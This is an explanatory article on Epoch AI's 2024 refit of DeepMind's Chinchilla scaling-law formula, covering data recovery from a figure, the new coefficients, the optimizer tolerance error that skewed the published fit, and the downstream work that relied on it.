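# Epoch AI's 2024 refit of the Chinchilla scaling law

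## What the Chinchilla paper estimated, and where its three methods disagreed

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper used three methods to estimate how much text a language model should be trained on for its size. Two of them gave about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The third, which fitted a formula for how a model's performance depends on its size and the amount of training text, implied about 70. In April 2024, four researchers at Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, refitted that formula to data they recovered from one of DeepMind's figures and also got about 20 (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, *Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024).

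A developer usually knows in advance how many chips it will have and for how long, and can train its largest model only once. The same amount of computation can train a large model briefly or a small model for longer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind looked for the combination of model size and training length that gives the best model, and trained a model called Chinchilla to test their answer. The paper and its formula are now known by the same name.

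### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss, L, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. A lower loss is better, and at a loss of 2 nats the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent (e^−2). Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss. They argued that it is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text because their dataset held more tokens than any run used.

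Three quantities describe a training run: the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the usual approximation linking them, C ≈ 6ND. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, for a total of 6N per token. Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations in detail for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

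The compute-optimal choice is the pair N and D with the lowest loss for a fixed C. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the optimal model size grows as C^0.73. By that estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's own Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on 300 billion tokens.

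Hoffmann and colleagues studied the question again with more than 400 training runs. The models ranged from about 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and the runs from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. An appendix lists 50 model sizes, the smallest with 44 million parameters. They trained many of these sizes several times, for different lengths.

### Three ways from training runs to advice

Approach 1 varies the training length at fixed model sizes. For each size, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues made four runs whose planned lengths spanned a factor of 16. They smoothed and interpolated each run's loss curve to estimate the loss at any amount of compute C. At each of 1,500 values of C, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its parameter count and the number of tokens it had trained on by then. A power law fitted to these points gives the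 optimal parameter count N as a function of C.

The planned length matters because developers lower the learning rate (the size of each update) during a run, and the run does best when this decline finishes at its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made short runs look worse than they needed to be, which biased the advice toward large models trained on little data. The two studies' advice also differed partly because they counted parameters differently. The earlier study left out the parameters of the embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors, while the Chinchilla paper included them, as Pearce and Song (2024) point out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*.

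Approach 2 varies model size at fixed compute. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP and, at each, trained models of many sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed. At a given budget, the final loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because small models lack capacity and large ones have had too little training. The researchers fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, took its lowest point as the optimal size, and then fitted a power law to the nine optima. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parabola, which is fitted against the logarithm of model size, as an approximation to the true loss curve that holds near the minimum.

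Approaches 1 and 2 produce only a rule for the optimum. Approach 3 fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs from the other two. The formula gives a loss for any N and D, including values far from the optimum, and Besiroglu and colleagues consider Approach 3 the most useful of the three for this reason. For example, a developer who expects many users may prefer a model that is smaller and trained for longer than the compute-optimal one, because it is cheaper to run. The developer can use the formula to calculate how much that choice raises the loss.

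### The loss formula and its optimum

The parametric loss formula is

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the part of language that no model can predict. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, where A sets the size of the penalty and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and β do the same for the penalty for finite training data. Hoffmann and colleagues report E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the first penalty by about 21 percent, and doubling the tokens cuts the second by about 18 percent.

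The optimum follows from a short calculation. Since C = 6ND, D equals C/(6N), and the loss at a fixed budget depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the first penalty falls and the second rises. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero. Taking it, multiplying by N and writing D again for C/(6N) gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, one percent more parameters would then lower the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. The two cost the same compute, so shifting the budget either way gains nothing. Solving for N takes two more steps. Replacing D by C/(6N) and collecting the powers of N gives

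N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)(C/6)^β

and taking the root gives

N_opt = G(C/6)^a, where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) and a = β/(α+β)

The rest of the budget goes to data, so D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^(1−a).

Dividing the second result by the first gives the optimal number of tokens per parameter, (1/G²)(C/6)^(1−2a). If a = 0.5, the exponent is zero, so the same ratio is optimal for every compute budget. Fixed rules such as "20 tokens per parameter" come from this case. The ratio rises with compute if a is below 0.5 and falls if a is above 0.5. With Kaplan and colleagues' value of 0.73, it would fall almost threefold with every tenfold increase in compute.

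The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters depends on G, and therefore on A and B, as well as on the exponent a. In an artificial example from Czech and colleagues, α = β = 0.31 and A = B = 400, so a is exactly 0.5, G is 1, and the optimum is one token per parameter. With the same exponents, a ratio of 20 needs a G of about 0.22. An error in A, B, α or β can therefore change the recommended ratio, while E has no effect on it.

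### How Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues found the five coefficients by minimizing the average Huber loss of the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses for each run. The equation in their paper shows a sum over the runs, but Besiroglu and colleagues report that the fit used the average. The Huber loss, a measure of fitting error separate from the model's own loss, is quadratic for differences smaller than a threshold δ and linear for larger ones, which keeps a few odd runs from dominating the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, equivalent to a difference of about 0.1 percent between predicted and observed loss. They found that larger values made the formula follow the small runs too closely and predict held-out large runs badly, while smaller values changed nothing.

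The search used L-BFGS, a standard optimizer. It starts from a guess and moves step by step toward a lower error, using the slope and an estimate of the curvature, and stops when further steps are expected to bring too little improvement. It can end in a local minimum, where the error is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall, so Hoffmann and colleagues started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of initial values and kept the best result.

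The Chinchilla paper estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeating the estimate on 100 random samples, each containing 80 percent of the data. Its intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the results.

### Where the three approaches disagreed

The table lists the paper's exponents and the optimal model size and token count that each approach gives for Gopher's compute budget, 5.76×10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues mark the model sizes for all three approaches in their figures, along with the token counts for Approaches 1 and 2. The token count for Approach 3 is calculated from C = 6ND.

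| | Exponent a | Interval for a | Optimal parameters | Optimal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Approach 2 | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Approach 3 | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 40 billion | about 2.4 trillion |

Approaches 1 and 2 agree within their uncertainty, at about 22 tokens per parameter. Approach 3 gives a model about 40 percent smaller, with about 60 tokens per parameter. Its interval for the exponent relating optimal model size to compute lies below the other two and is 0.001 wide, compared with 0.014 for Approach 1 and 0.072 for Approach 2. The interval does not contain the approach's published estimate of 0.46.

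An appendix to the paper shows how the gap grows with scale. It lists the number of tokens that would make a model of a given size compute-optimal:

| Parameters | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 7.7 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20.1 trillion |
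| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

The three approaches give nearly the same estimate of the optimal amount of training text for the smallest model in the table. At a trillion parameters, Approach 3's estimate is more than four times Approach 1's. Approach 3's ratio rises from 23 to 94 tokens per parameter across the table, so "about 70" describes the published fit only at the scale of the largest models of the time.

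Hoffmann and colleagues called the three predictions "comparable" and stressed that all of them showed that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, and that existing models were too large for their compute budgets. They were right about that, and the difference between exponents of 0.46 and 0.50 looks minor next to the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues. However, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, count the discrepancies between the approaches among the valid concerns about the Chinchilla paper.

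The paper offers an explanation for why Approach 3 gives smaller optimal models. The formula fitted runs below about 10^21 FLOP less well than larger ones, and the Huber loss treated many of these small runs as outliers, so the larger runs influenced the result more. Hoffmann and colleagues had also noticed that the line of optimal model sizes bends downward as compute grows, because power laws fitted to the first, middle and last third of the points from Approach 1 had different slopes. A fit influenced more by the larger runs would then follow the flatter part of the curve and give smaller models at high compute.

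This guess was reasonable. If it was right, Approach 3 was the best guide to large budgets, and the other two approaches overstated the optimal model size. But the paper contains no test of it, such as a refit without the small runs, and the guess doesn't explain why the confidence interval was so narrow. The actual cause was an optimizer that had stopped too early.

### The Chinchilla model

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from the three estimates that the best model for Gopher's compute budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose the upper end, citing the dataset and computational efficiency, and trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

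Chinchilla did better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text datasets. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0. The two models also differed in optimizer, tokenizer and data mix, but the comparison was still strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget.

Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla could not show which of the three approaches was right, because all three put Gopher far from the optimum. Even the published formula, which comes from Approach 3, predicts that Chinchilla would beat Gopher. With the unrounded coefficients, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in the Chinchilla paper's source files, it gives a loss of 1.967 nats for Gopher, 1.921 for Chinchilla, and 1.918 for the optimum under Approach 3, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues never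 trained that third model, and Gopher and Chinchilla were their only comparable runs at this scale.

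## Refitting the formula to data recovered from a figure

The Chinchilla paper shows the losses of its training runs in a scatter plot rather than a table. Each dot represents one run. Its horizontal position gives the training compute, its vertical position the model size, and its colour the final loss. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered these values from the plot and refitted the parametric loss formula to them.

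### Reading numbers from coloured dots

The plot is a vector graphic, so the PDF stores each dot as a drawing instruction with coordinates and a fill colour. Besiroglu and colleagues saved the PDF as SVG, a text format for vector graphics, and wrote a program that collected the position and colour of every dot. They used the positions of the axis labels to convert the coordinates into compute and model size. The number of training tokens then follows from C = 6ND.

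Epoch AI read each run's loss from the colour bar beside the plot, which runs from 2 to 5 nats on a logarithmic scale. They matched each colour on the bar to a loss, pixel by pixel, then looked up the colour of each dot. The bar has only 256 colours, so this gives the loss to within about 0.01 nats, or 0.015 for the highest losses. One step on the bar is 0.36 percent of the loss, so rounding to the nearest colour can shift a loss by up to 0.18 percent. This is small compared with the differences between runs, but it exceeds the 0.1 percent threshold above which the Huber loss is linear, so rounding alone moves some runs into that range.

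Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs from the plot, out of the more than 400 that Hoffmann and colleagues mention. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law studies that includes new fits to the same 245 points, lists errors in the recovery as a risk. Errors were most likely in the model sizes, because the vertical axis has no tick marks and Besiroglu and colleagues had to assume that the middle of a label such as "10B" sits exactly at 10 billion parameters.

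### An outside check of the model sizes

The blogger behind Shape of Code, a software-engineering blog, tested the recovery in an April 2024 post, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, working directly from the PDF's drawing instructions without converting them to SVG. The compute values matched Epoch's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10 percent.

The disagreement came from the value assigned to one dashed line. The blogger had set the vertical scale from two reference points, the top edge of the plot at 100 billion parameters and the dashed line at "40B". Besiroglu replied that the line was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, judging by the published values for Gopher's budget. The blogger then found a matching line in the neighbouring plot, which has model size on its horizontal axis, and measured it at 39.554 billion.

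Because the axis is logarithmic, a 1 percent error in the line could become a 10 percent error in the model sizes. The line is 0.4 powers of ten below the top of the plot and the smallest models are more than three powers of ten below the top, so the error grows about eightfold between the line and those models. The other label positions in Epoch's code also put the line at 39.55 billion. Epoch's model sizes were therefore right, and the sizes still labeled "corrected" in the post are too large.

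The post's refit still shows how much an error of this size would matter. With the larger model sizes, A rises from 514.0 to 548.5 and B falls by 0.1 percent, while E, α and β stay the same to two decimals. No coefficient moves by more than about one standard error in the post's bootstrap estimates. Schaeffer and colleagues later ran Epoch's code with three sets of parameter counts for the same models. The counts differ by up to 15 percent, but each set gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

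### The new coefficients

Besiroglu and colleagues used the same formula, Huber loss and grid of starting values as Hoffmann and colleagues. They left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter and fitted the remaining 240. To estimate the standard errors, they drew 4,000 bootstrap samples, each of 240 runs picked at random with replacement, and repeated the fit on each. The table shows their four-decimal coefficients beside the unrounded published fit.

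| | Refit | Standard error | Published fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.8172 | 0.03 | 1.6934 |
| A | 482.01 | 124.58 | 406.4 |
| B | 2085.43 | 1293.23 | 410.7 |
| α | 0.3478 | 0.02 | 0.3392 |
| β | 0.3658 | 0.02 | 0.2849 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.512 | 0.018 | 0.456 |

The first version of the paper also gives a fit with A = 514.0 and B = 2115.2, which Shape of Code started from. The two fits differ by much less than the standard errors.

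The refit hardly changes the model-size term, but the penalty for finite data shrinks faster as the data grows, and the loss approaches a higher floor. At Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty is 0.142 nats under the published fit and 0.075 under the refit. More text can therefore reduce the loss by less, and the optimum moves toward larger models.

To test whether the fits differ by more than chance, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that the published coefficients were the best fit to all of DeepMind's runs, and that the recovered runs were a random subset of them. The refitted values should then scatter around the published ones, and the bootstrap shows how widely. Let μ be the published values of log A, log B, log E, α and β, let ν be the refitted values, and let Σ be the covariance matrix from the 4,000 samples. The quantity

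(μ − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − ν)

is the squared distance between the two fits, measured in units of the expected scatter. Under the assumption it follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. The p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large, is below 10^−60.

Tested one at a time, E (p = 1.5×10^−6) and β (p = 4.3×10^−5) differ significantly from the published values, while A, B and α do not. Even the fivefold difference in B is not significant, because B and β rise and fall together. A higher β lowers the data penalty at every D and a higher B offsets this, so the data don't determine B well by itself. The same is true of A. The joint test takes these correlations into account, which is why its result is much more extreme. The exact power of ten in that result means little, because 4,000 samples are too few to check whether the scatter is still normal that far out, but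 the separate results for E and β are strong enough to show a difference without it.

These tests cannot rule out that DeepMind plotted its data wrongly, a possibility that Besiroglu and colleagues raised. But the optimizer stopped too early, which explains the mismatch without a plotting error.

### What the two fits recommend

For the budget that Gopher and Chinchilla shared, 5.76×10^23 FLOP, C/6 is 9.6×10^22. With the refit, αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9, so

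G = (167.6/762.9)^(1/0.7136) ≈ 0.12

N_opt ≈ 0.12 × (9.6×10^22)^0.5126 ≈ 72 billion

The remaining compute is enough for 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. The result is almost exactly the model DeepMind trained. The unrounded published fit gives G = 1.30 and a = 0.4565, which reproduce Approach 3's 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 per parameter.

Besiroglu and colleagues put the published fit's ratio at roughly 70 tokens per parameter, which its unrounded coefficients give at about 4×10^24 FLOP. Rounding the exponents changes the ratio more than the difference between that budget and Chinchilla's does. With the exponents printed in the Chinchilla paper, 0.34 and 0.28, the same calculation gives 93 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget.

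If the refit is right, a developer who followed the published fit at this scale would have trained a 40-billion-parameter model with a loss only about 0.003 nats above the optimum. The optimal model would reach the same loss with about 11 percent less compute. At 10^26 FLOP, however, the published fit recommends more than 90 tokens per parameter while the refit recommends 16, and the share of compute wasted by following the published fit rises to about 23 percent.

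### How many runs the published interval would need

The published 80 percent interval for a runs from 0.454 to 0.455. The refit's standard error of 0.018 gives an 80 percent interval from about 0.489 to 0.535, which overlaps the intervals of Approaches 1 and 2. Its width is 2 × 1.28 × 0.018 = 0.046, 46 times that of the published interval.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 46 times narrower needs about 46², or 2,100, times as many runs, roughly 510,000 in total. Besiroglu and colleagues rounded the ratio up to 50 and got 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500 runs.

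The estimate of half a million runs is uncertain. The published endpoints are rounded to three decimals, so the interval could be almost 0.002 wide, which would need only about 130,000 runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used 80 percent of the data in each bootstrap sample. If they sampled without replacement, the samples overlapped so much that the estimates would vary only about half as much as in an ordinary bootstrap. Using 400 runs instead of 240 would narrow the interval by roughly another fifth. Together, the overlap and the extra runs would reduce the expected width to about 0.018, still many times the published width.

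Besiroglu and colleagues also considered whether Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted losses from many points within each run, which would have given them hundreds of thousands of values. They thought this unlikely. The Chinchilla paper describes a fit to final losses, and losses from earlier in a run would be too high because the learning rate had not yet come down. Losses from the last part of a run would avoid this problem, but they are too similar to add much information. For 500 runs with 1,000 losses each and a correlation of 0.5 within each run, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the data would carry only about as much information as 1,000 independent values.

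A realistic interval is wide at large budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues found the refit compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP and above. If its central estimate of 16 is correct, training at 40 would waste about 7 percent of the compute, and training at 4 would waste about 16 percent. The refit is precise enough to reject the published advice for such a budget, but it can't establish that 20 tokens per parameter is right. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) likewise found in *Ambiguous Fits* that versions of the formula that fit 123 of the recovered runs about equally well predict quite different losses at 300 times the largest budget.

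### The five runs left out

The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside each used about 10^19 FLOP. They were large models trained on very little text, with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models trained with similar compute, and the researchers could not say why. In an appendix, they repeated the analysis with all 245 runs and concluded that their main findings still held, though the coefficients were more uncertain.

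The case against the published fit still holds when the five runs are included. The joint test gives a p-value of 2×10^−35, and E and β still differ significantly from their published values. Including the runs raises β from 0.366 to 0.452, further from the published value.

The coefficients printed in the appendix for the fit to all 245 runs do not support the agreement with 20 tokens per parameter. The appendix gives a = 0.512 and an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter, but the coefficients give an a of about 0.57 and, at Chinchilla's budget, an optimum of about 6 tokens per parameter (about 10 with the exponents rounded to 0.35 and 0.45). They give 25.6 only at around 2×10^19 FLOP, a budget tens of thousands of times smaller. The main table also gives 0.512 for the 240 runs, so that value may have been copied into the appendix by mistake.

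The next table compares the three fits. The exponents a and the ratios are calculated from the coefficients.

| | Published fit | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.89 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 12,530 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| a | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Tokens per parameter at 10^21 FLOP | 34 | 22 | 15 |
| Tokens per parameter at 5.76×10^23 FLOP | 59 | 18 | 6 |

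Five of the 245 runs can do this because they had so little training data. Fitting their high losses requires a very large data penalty at small D, which raises both B and β. With a higher β, the penalty shrinks quickly as D grows, to 0.041 nats at 1.4 trillion tokens, so by the formula, compute is better spent on parameters than on more data. At 10^21 FLOP, within the range of the runs, the two refits are fairly close. Most of the gap comes from extrapolating to a budget several hundred times larger.

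Six tokens per parameter is still not a credible alternative to 20. With the five runs included, the standard error of B is 61,557, almost five times the estimate of B, and an 80 percent interval for a would run from about 0.53 to 0.61. That interval barely overlaps the one from Approach 2 and does not overlap the one from Approach 1. Choosing a compute-optimal model doesn't require a formula that holds at 0.4 tokens per parameter, where a formula with five coefficients may well fail. Leaving the runs out was reasonable, but the refit matches Approaches 1 and 2 only when they are excluded.

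Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, went further and dropped the ten runs with the fewest training tokens, arguing that such short runs have not yet settled into a power law. They tried removing between 0 and 40 runs, in steps of five, and kept the cutoff with the smallest average standard error. Using a formula with separate terms for a model's width and depth, they got a data exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01, much closer to the 0.37 of the 240-run refit than to the 0.45 of the fit to all 245. This gives some support for dropping very short runs, but choosing the cutoff by standard error favours runs the formula already fits well. The range of tokens per parameter in the data can also affect the estimated optimum more directly. When *(Mis)Fitting* restricted fits to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio above 10^22 FLOP came out below 18, and with only runs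 of at least 22 it came out above 22.

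## Why the published fit was wrong, and which work had relied on it

When Epoch AI posted its preprint on 15 April 2024, it could show that the published coefficients were wrong but could not explain why. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that they had asked the Chinchilla authors for help and received no answer. After the preprint appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla authors, publicly explained that the optimizer had stopped before reaching the minimum. Epoch's revised version of 15 May includes this explanation and describes a second problem, the rounding of the printed coefficients.

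The exchange also led to a promise to correct the paper and release the original data. In June 2026 the preprint server still listed only the 29 March 2022 version of the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, which gives the old coefficients with no warning. The data have apparently not been released either, since studies from 2025 and 2026, such as *(Mis)Fitting* and the one by Liu and Gore, still used Epoch's reconstruction.

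### How the search stopped early

Hoffmann and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a version of L-BFGS that can keep parameters within set bounds. They minimized the average Huber loss over the runs rather than the sum, and left the optimizer's stopping tolerances at their defaults. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but with those tolerances it can change where the search stops.

SciPy's *minimize(method=’L-BFGS-B’)*, a documentation page for a widely used Python library, gives the defaults as 2.22×10^−9 for the improvement in one step and 10^−5 for the gradient. If f_k is the value of the minimized quantity after step k, SciPy ends the search when

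(f_k − f_(k+1)) / max(|f_k|, |f_(k+1)|, 1) ≤ 2.22×10^−9

or when no component of the gradient is larger than 10^−5. For values of f above 1, the first rule is relative, and dividing f by the number of runs would make little difference. Below 1 the denominator stays at 1, so the threshold is absolute. The gradient threshold is always absolute. Averaging over 400 runs therefore makes every improvement and every slope 400 times smaller, while both thresholds stay the same.

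For an error r larger than δ = 0.001, the Huber loss is δ(|r| − δ/2), so a formula that is typically off by 1 percent has an average loss of about 0.001 × 0.0095, or roughly 10^−5. This average, which the optimizer is minimizing, is about as small as the slope it treats as zero.

A rough calculation shows how averaging the loss could stop the search near the published coefficients. On the 240 recovered runs, the average Huber loss is about 5.1×10^−6 for the unrounded published fit and 4.2×10^−6 for the refit, as calculated from Epoch's likelihoods, given below. The optimizer works with the logarithm of B, which differs by 1.6 between the two fits. The average slope between them is therefore about 6×10^−7, far below the threshold of 10^−5, so the optimizer could stop anywhere along the way. If the loss is summed over the 240 runs instead, the slope is about 1.3×10^−4, or 13 times the threshold,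 and the search continues.

The slope is so small because an increase in B nearly cancels an increase in β, which leaves a long, almost flat valley where many pairs of values fit about equally well. Using 4,500 starting points did not solve this, because the searches could stop there before reaching the lowest point, and the best result was then only the best of the unfinished searches.

According to Epoch, Borgeaud attributed the bad fit to a "high loss scale". The phrase is confusing because averaging the losses makes the minimized quantity smaller. It makes sense if "scale" means the tolerance relative to that quantity, since that ratio was too high. Summing the losses, multiplying their average by a large constant, or tightening the tolerances would each have fixed the problem.

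The early stop also explains the very narrow confidence intervals. The best fit varies between bootstrap samples, mainly along the valley. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted every sample with the same procedure, so each search stopped at nearly the same place, before the differences between samples could have much effect. The published interval for a, only 0.001 wide, reflects the small spread of these early stopping points.

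### Rounding made the fit look worse

Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28, but the source files of their paper have 0.2849. This small difference matters because β is the exponent on the number of training tokens, D, which is very large. At 10^11 tokens, the data penalty B/D^β is 0.302 nats with the unrounded exponent and 0.342 with the rounded one. Rounding therefore multiplies the penalty by 10^(11 × 0.0049), or 1.13.

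The bias raises the predicted loss for every run, by 0.08 nats at 5 billion tokens and 0.03 nats at 500 billion. Rounding E down from 1.6934 to 1.69 and α up from 0.3392 to 0.34 offsets only a small part of the increase.

Besiroglu and colleagues measured the effect with a likelihood, the probability that a fit assigns to the observed losses. They turned the Huber loss into a probability distribution for the misses r in the logarithm of the loss, with density proportional to exp(−Huber(r/σ)), and chose the best scale σ for each fit. With δ as small as 0.001, this is almost exactly a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of its peak. The log-likelihood of n runs is then close to −n(1 + ln 2m), where m is the average size of the misses. Solving for m gives the third column of the table. The last column repeats the ratios for Chinchilla's compute budget.

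| | Log-likelihood, 240 runs | Average miss | Optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published fit, rounded | 562 | 1.8% | 93 |
| Published fit, unrounded | 838 | 0.56% | 59 |
| Refit | 880 | 0.47% | 18 |

Rounding accounts for 276 of the 318 points between the first row and the last. The first version of Epoch's paper tested only the rounded coefficients, so its finding that the published formula fits the data very badly was mostly a finding about rounding. (It gives their log-likelihood as 635, which is in fact twice the gap between 880 and 562, the statistic used in the test. The p-value beside it, 5×10^−135, is correct for 562.)

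The remaining 42 points are still too many to be due to chance. Doubling them and comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 10^−16. But the unrounded published fit describes the runs fairly well, with errors only about a fifth larger than the refit's, even though it recommends three times as many tokens per parameter. Someone with the unrounded coefficients would hardly have noticed a problem from a plot of predicted against observed losses.

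### Repeating the mistake

The best evidence for Borgeaud's diagnosis is that the error can be reproduced. In an online discussion of the preprint, a commenter writing as one of its authors reported that fitting the reconstructed data with an averaged Huber loss and the default tolerances gives exactly the published law. The commenter said Epoch could not tell whether its reconstruction matched the original data exactly, but took the result as a sign that the reconstruction was good enough.

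This test of the diagnosis is hard to improve on without DeepMind's code. Five coefficients are unlikely to match by accident, and a single cause explains both the odd coefficients and the narrow confidence intervals.

The match is weaker evidence that the reconstruction is accurate. A badly distorted set of points would probably have made the search stop somewhere else. But the narrow published intervals suggest that the stopping point depends little on which runs are in the sample, so the match might not have revealed modest errors in the data. The outside check of the model sizes and compute values from the PDF is better evidence about such errors.

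### Whether it was a replication

Another participant in the discussion objected that "Replication attempt" in the title of Epoch's paper suggested Epoch had trained new models and failed to confirm the Chinchilla result, when it had only reanalysed one figure. The critic thought the tone needlessly confrontational and proposed "Chinchilla Scaling: Reanalyzed". The commenter writing as an author replied that one of the three approaches does not replicate, because of a software bug in the optimizer, and asked what else they should have said.

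The critic is right about the word, because Epoch trained no models and so could not reveal a fault in DeepMind's training runs, and its work supports the paper's main advice. The reply is right that Approach 3, done as the paper describes, doesn't give the published coefficients. The mistake was to use the optimizer's default tolerances on such a small quantity. "Software bug" is not quite accurate, since the optimizer stops at those thresholds as documented.

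Some readers also asked why Epoch had measured dots in a figure instead of requesting the data. The same commenter said that Epoch had requested it but received no reply until the preprint was out, which matches the account in the preprint.

### The work that used the old coefficients

Because the formula covers models away from the optimum, other researchers had used its coefficients for many purposes. In the announcement of their paper, Besiroglu and colleagues listed some of this work and said that many of the results may need revision:

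- Sardana and Frankle's *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2023) added the cost of running a model to the cost of training it. They had no training runs of their own at the time and relied on the published formula.
- Faiz and colleagues used it to weigh the carbon footprint of training against the loss.
- Corrêa and colleagues used it to choose the size and training length of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open-source model.
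- The blogger nostalgebraist used it in *chinchilla's wild implications* to argue that developers might run out of training text.
- At Epoch itself, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson used it to study the trade-off between training and running costs, and David Owen cited it in work on predicting benchmark scores. Epoch's forecast of the compute needed to automate research also depended on it.

The old values still appear online. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post written two months after the Chinchilla paper, plots a loss curve that levels off at 1.69 nats. With the refit, it would level off at about 1.82 nats. As of June 2026, the curve was unchanged, and the only reference to Epoch's paper was a link in a comment.

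The correction matters little for small models. At roughly 1.8×10^19 FLOP, enough to train a model with 350 million parameters, the unrounded published fit and the refit both give an optimal ratio of about 24 tokens per parameter. The rounded coefficients give 34 at that budget.

The error had a larger effect on work about the compute needed to run models. Suppose a developer wants a model with half of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and the same loss. Under the unrounded published fit, this model needs 2.6 trillion training tokens and 8 percent less training compute than Chinchilla, so it takes less compute both to train and to run. Under the refit, it needs 3.6 trillion tokens and 30 percent more training compute than Chinchilla. A model uses about two FLOP per parameter to process a token, so the smaller model saves 7×10^10 FLOP per token, and this saving exceeds the extra training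 compute only after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. Small models can still be the better choice for a popular service, but the published fit understated the compute needed to train them.

The published fit also overestimated the gain from very long training. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 160 billion, the unrounded published fit predicts that the loss will fall by 0.19 nats, while the refit predicts 0.13. Both numbers are extrapolations, since the longest run used to derive the scaling law had 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of 15 trillion. The refit's prediction is the better guess, but the Chinchilla data can't confirm it.

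The refit also somewhat weakens the argument about running out of text. For Chinchilla, the rounded published formula gives a parameter penalty of 0.083 nats and a data penalty of 0.163, so about two-thirds of the reducible loss comes from limited data. With the refit, the penalties are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075.

Under the rounded published formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941 nats, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.936, so adding parameters could never make up for the missing text. The refit reverses this, giving 1.949 for the infinite model and 1.974 for Chinchilla. A model with about 2.2 trillion parameters trained on the same 300 billion tokens would match Chinchilla, but wastefully, using about seven times as much training compute. Gopher is short of data under either formula, with a data penalty of 0.132 nats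 and a parameter penalty of 0.050 in the refit.

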